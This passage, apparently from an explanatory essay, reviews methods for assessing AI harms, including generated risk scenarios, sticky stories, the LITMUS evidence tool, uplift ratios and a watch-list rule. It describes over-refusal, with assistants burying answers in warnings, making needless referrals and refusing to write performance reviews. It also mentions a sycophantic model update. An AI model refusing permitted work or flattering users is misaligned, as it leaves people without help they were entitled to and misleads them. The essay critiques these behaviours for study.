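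Newer ratings are similarly high. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used GPT-4o-mini to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do or assist with 2,078 office tasks. The 45 workers who rated a sample from their own jobs gave an average plausibility of 4.03 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash rated all the scenarios, with an average of 4.81. When GPT-4o rated 370 of them again, the two models' ratings fell in the same category (plausible, neutral or implausible) in 98.9% of cases. This is little evidence that the models can identify implausible scenarios, because any two raters that label almost everything plausible will usually agree.

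The researchers limited the model to five scenarios per task, partly to avoid highly speculative cases. When they added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a red-teaming study, they had to create a new category for geopolitical and security risks, because none of the 8,356 generated scenarios covered them. The generated scenarios were believable but missed this kind of harm, even though it had already occurred.

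Severity ratings can hide neglected harms too. The second most common category, the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, had 1,782 scenarios, and 79% of them were labeled "limited" severity. A team that kept only "high" and "critical" entries would delete most of them. La Malfa and colleagues warn that this kind of harm is easy to miss because it is gradual.

The wording of a scale can also mix up plausibility and probability. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* instructs judges to treat plausibility as likelihood by 2029 in the United States. Fixing a date and a country makes the question clearer. But a score of 2 means a "weak/unsupported mechanism", which is a broken or missing step, and a harm with a sound mechanism can still be unlikely by 2029. The instructions also tell judges that most solid cases score 4, which probably pulls scores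 towards 4.

### Why people write and keep vivid harms

Dull harms don't hold people's attention. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology company's meetings on responsible AI (RAI) and found that many data scientists ignored the subject. One immediately said that a project raised no RAI concerns. The researchers suspect that people had grown numb after seeing so many similar headlines about bias.

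Their remedy was the "sticky story", a short account of harm done by the reader's own system. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours during a shareholder meeting. The company then faces a viral post, an investigation and millions in fines.

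Nahar and colleagues wanted stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. Their criteria didn't include likelihood, and several steps of their method favour unusual events. GPT-4o writes a story for each pairing of a harm and a stakeholder, then rewrites the stories to be less typical. A program sorts the results into ten groups by meaning and picks stories from the five smallest groups. GPT-4o then makes these stories more concrete and severe, and selects the two with the worst consequences.

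They compared 120 such stories with 120 that the same model wrote from a simple prompt:

| Judged to be | Sticky stories | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 99.2% | 68.3% |
| Surprising | 78.3% | 35.4% |
| Concrete | 100% | 1.7% |
| Relevant | 89.2% | 97.9% |

In the main study, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either sticky or ordinary ones. Those who got sticky stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first, and added 1.4 new categories of harm on average. Those who got ordinary stories went from 7.5 minutes to 8.3 and added 0.3 categories. More time doesn't necessarily mean more thought, since confused readers are also slow, but the added categories suggest that people were thinking as well as reading.

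Nobody rated the likelihood of the stories or of the harms that participants then listed, so it is unknown whether this engagement came with lower likelihood. The drop in relevance may be a sign that it did, and the researchers say that some stories were overly dramatic. One participant called a story "very implausible" and another found one "a little far-fetched".

Yet an implausible story can lead to a plausible harm. The participant who said "very implausible" worked on code generation and had listed no harms before reading the stories. They went on to accept that a model could work less well on code written by people who don't use English.

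It therefore makes sense to use vivid stories to start a discussion but leave them off the list. A story that stays on the list will draw attention from duller entries for months, and its details will make it seem more probable than it is. The accessible lift should be listed as "the system postpones repairs to equipment that few people use but some depend on", and the shareholder meeting should be left out.

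### What false alarms cost

Reviewing far-fetched harms takes time. One person spending half a minute on each of the 8,356 workplace scenarios would need about 70 hours to read them all.

People also pay less attention to warnings after repeated false alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. If nine of every ten warnings have been false, a product team will reasonably give the next one less attention, even if it is real. The numbness that Nahar and colleagues describe is similar, although the headlines that caused it were true. People had stopped listening because the warnings didn't seem to concern their work.

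Assistants can also burden users by refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, or by burying the answer in warnings. Needless referrals to a person are a related problem, and in DiscernBench they rose more than sevenfold when models took advice from specialist agents. Whoever receives the referrals then has to find the few that matter among many more needless ones. An answer with five unnecessary warnings would still count as compliance in that test, so hedging is harder to measure than refusal.

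Refusing can itself cause harm. If the assistant declines to write performance reviews because they might be unfair, the manager will write them alone, perhaps from memory. The refusal protects employees only if the manager's reviews are fairer than the ones the assistant would have written.

Knowing who is asking would reduce both kinds of mistake, because an assistant without information about the user has to warn everyone or no one. Kempermann and colleagues used a scale that rates the likelihood of harm for a particular user separately from its severity. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income, but the same advice may carry little risk for somebody with savings.

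### Asking for evidence

One way to cut false alarms is to require evidence for every entry. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, built a tool at IBM that does this automatically. A user supplies a description of a product and a kind of risk, such as unfair discrimination. The tool then works as follows:

1. It combines the two into a claim that this risk applies to this product.
2. It splits the claim into smaller ones, each about one part of the product.
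3. It searches the web and sorts the passages it finds into those that support a small claim and those that contradict it.
4. It estimates from these passages how likely each small claim is to be true.
5. It accepts the whole claim if more than half of the small ones have support.

For a test, the researchers took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and rewrote them as descriptions of products that had not yet failed. ChatGPT supplied another 120 pairs in which the risk did not apply. They ran every pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't, and compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, working alone:

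| | False alarms (of 120) | Missed risks (of 200) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 33 | 4 | 0.91 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 11 | 23 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 32 | 1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 55 | 0 | 0.87 |

Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS isn't sensitive to the wording of the claim. The F1 scores support this, but only because two large changes cancel out. With the negative wording, LITMUS raised a third as many false alarms but missed almost six times as many risks. A team could therefore choose the positive wording when a missed harm would be worse than a false alarm, and the negative wording when reviewers are short of time.

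With the positive wording, LITMUS was no better than the model alone. If six of the 24 kinds of risk in its classification applied to a product, the rates in the table imply that LITMUS would flag about six real risks and five false ones.

LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources, which a reviewer can open and read. When the researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only 18.7% had the right author, year, venue and link.

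However, requiring evidence can exclude neglected harms. LITMUS gives the same verdict whether it finds evidence against a harm or no evidence at all, so it rejects harms that nobody has written about. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a risk absent from the literature may be the most important one to flag. LITMUS also doesn't estimate how likely or severe a risk is, so it can't identify harms that are real but too rare to matter.

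Evidence cited against a harm can also fail to address it. One test case came from the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying division because its price predictions were inaccurate. LITMUS found research describing highly accurate models of house prices and concluded that poor performance was not a risk. The research showed that accurate predictions were possible, which doesn't rule out harm from a system that makes inaccurate ones.

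### Writing out the path

A team can test whether a harm with no literature is plausible by writing down each step from the assistant's output to the injured person. Govers and colleagues included a simpler version of this in the prompt for their brainstorming tool. The prompt gives "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good example and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one, because only the first describes how the harm comes about. But the good example covers only one step, and indirect harms need several.

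For the untrained newcomers, the path might read:

1. Reviews describe training others as helpfulness.
2. Panels promote people whose reviews describe leadership.
3. Employees notice who gets promoted and why.
4. Fewer of them volunteer to train newcomers.
5. Nobody else takes over the training.

People who know the company can now dispute specific steps. They may say that step 3 is doubtful because panels never explain their decisions, or that step 5 fails because training is part of somebody's job. They can discard the feud between departments, because nobody can say what the assistant would write to start it.

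A fluent writer or language model can write a path connecting almost anything to anything, so each step should come with an observation that would show it to be false, such as a steady number of volunteers after two rounds of promotions. Writers also tend to leave out the people who get in the way. When Murray and colleagues asked a model to estimate the success of cyberattacks, they told it to allow for friction, such as the time attackers lose correcting the AI's mistakes. In the promotion example, friction could come from a panel member who has worked with the second employee and objects.

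### Comparing with what people do without AI

A path can be sound at every step and still describe something that would have happened anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a test for this in the case of people who want to do damage. It compares three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is the uplift ratio:

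U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. The AI-only condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's work.

The design also suits harms that nobody intends if the researchers count harms instead of successes. They could give managers pairs of notes that describe comparable work in different terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers writing alone produce an unfair contrast in 20% of pairs, the assistant alone does so in 35%, and managers who edit its drafts do so in 30%. The rate with the assistant is then 1.5 times the rate without it, so some of the harm would not have happened otherwise. The managers' editing removes only a third of the 15 percentage points that the assistant adds.

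A ratio doesn't measure how many cases are added. A harm that rises from one in a million to five in a million has a ratio of 5, and one that rises from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 1.5, but the second adds 25,000 times as many cases. A team should also look at the difference between the two rates.

The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system has given people a new ability. In a small group, however, this may happen by chance. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI, the true success rate without it could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

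Test tasks also have to stand in for real ones. Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they choose a safe task and hope that performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one. This problem is smaller for performance reviews, but a manager who writes about fictional employees for an hour may take more or less care than one with 12 real reviews due on Friday.

Comparing an assistant with life before AI can also make it too easy to excuse harm, because a better-designed assistant might be fairer than both the current one and managers writing alone. Who is harmed may also change even if the rate of harm stays the same. Managers writing alone may favour different people for different reasons, while one assistant used in many firms could put the same kind of employee at a disadvantage everywhere.

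### The case against filtering by probability

Scenario planners object to removing harms for seeming improbable. They use scenarios to prepare for events that people don't expect, and those are the events to which people give low probabilities. Their usual example is Shell, whose planners had managers think through a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. One famous success doesn't show how many other scenarios came to nothing, but arithmetic provides a better argument.

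Suppose a team has listed 100 independent harms, each with a 1% chance of occurring this year. A rule that deletes every harm below 5% would remove all of them. Nearly all these harms would probably not occur, but the chance that at least one would is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Automated tools can hide which risks they discard. In *GUARD-D-LLM*, an early example by Narayanan and Vishwakarma (2024), 30 agents each assess a product for one kind of risk and another agent searches the web for known problems. The program removes low and negligible risks before it writes the report, so the reader never sees them. Narayanan and Vishwakarma acknowledge that such assessments can overlook real risks.

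Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ranked risks from their network of simulated stakeholders. Prioritizing stakeholders with the most connections produced the highest overall quality, 4.05 out of 5 on a score that included plausibility and likelihood, and a novelty score of 3.18. Prioritizing stakeholders who link otherwise separate groups, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist, raised novelty to 3.48. But the raters scored only risks that matched something a human practitioner had already listed, which excluded the least expected ideas.

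The planners' objection is a good reason to keep improbable harms visible, but not to spend money on all of them. A team that treats 100 unlikely harms as urgent will have little time for the likely ones.

### Trying out a two-list rule

A simple compromise is to keep two lists. The action list holds harms the team will work on now. The watch list holds harms with a believable path but a low or unknown probability, and for each one the team records an observable trigger for moving it to the action list. The team deletes a proposed harm only if it makes no sense, would hurt nobody, would happen just as much without the assistant, or depends on a step that no foreseeable change could make possible.

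Applied to the performance reviews, the rule gives these results:

| Proposed harm | Result | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An employee loses a promotion because of wording. | Action | The path is credible and many people use the assistant. |
| Newcomers go untrained. | Watch | Fewer people volunteer to train others after a round of promotions. |
| The assistant emails reviews to the whole team. | Watch | The company plans to connect the assistant to email. |
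| The assistant swaps the reviews of two people with the same name. | Action | It is very rare, but adding a staff number to each review costs almost nothing. |
| An employee is upset by a rating the manager had already chosen. | Delete | It would happen anyway. |

The swapped reviews show that probability shouldn't be the only criterion for acting on a harm, because an easy fix can justify action on a harm that would otherwise be too rare to address.

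The rule's weak point is the trigger. Before OpenAI's sycophantic update, staff knew of the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it, so it was in effect on a watch list but not monitored. A trigger such as "the new version agrees with false statements more often than the old one" would have required staff to measure it. For Zillow, the trigger could have been a growing gap between predicted and actual sale prices. Both are easy to name in hindsight, but a team choosing triggers in advance will sometimes choose the wrong ones.

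The time required is easier to estimate. Suppose that 200 harms survive the deletions, 20 with a 20% chance of occurring in a year and 180 with a 1% chance. The team should expect four harms from the first group and 1.8 from the second, so if it kept only the first group, it would miss about 31% of the harms that occur. Spending five minutes on each of the 180 triggers every three months takes 60 hours a year. If the triggers work half the time, the team gets early warning of about one harm a year, which is worth 60 hours if the harm is serious.

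The result depends heavily on the 1% estimate for the unlikely harms. If the true figure were 3%, 5.4 of them would occur each year, more than from the action list. If it were 0.1%, the team would spend about 670 hours for each early warning. A team can learn which is closer by counting how many harms on the watch list occur each year, and can shorten the list if almost none do.
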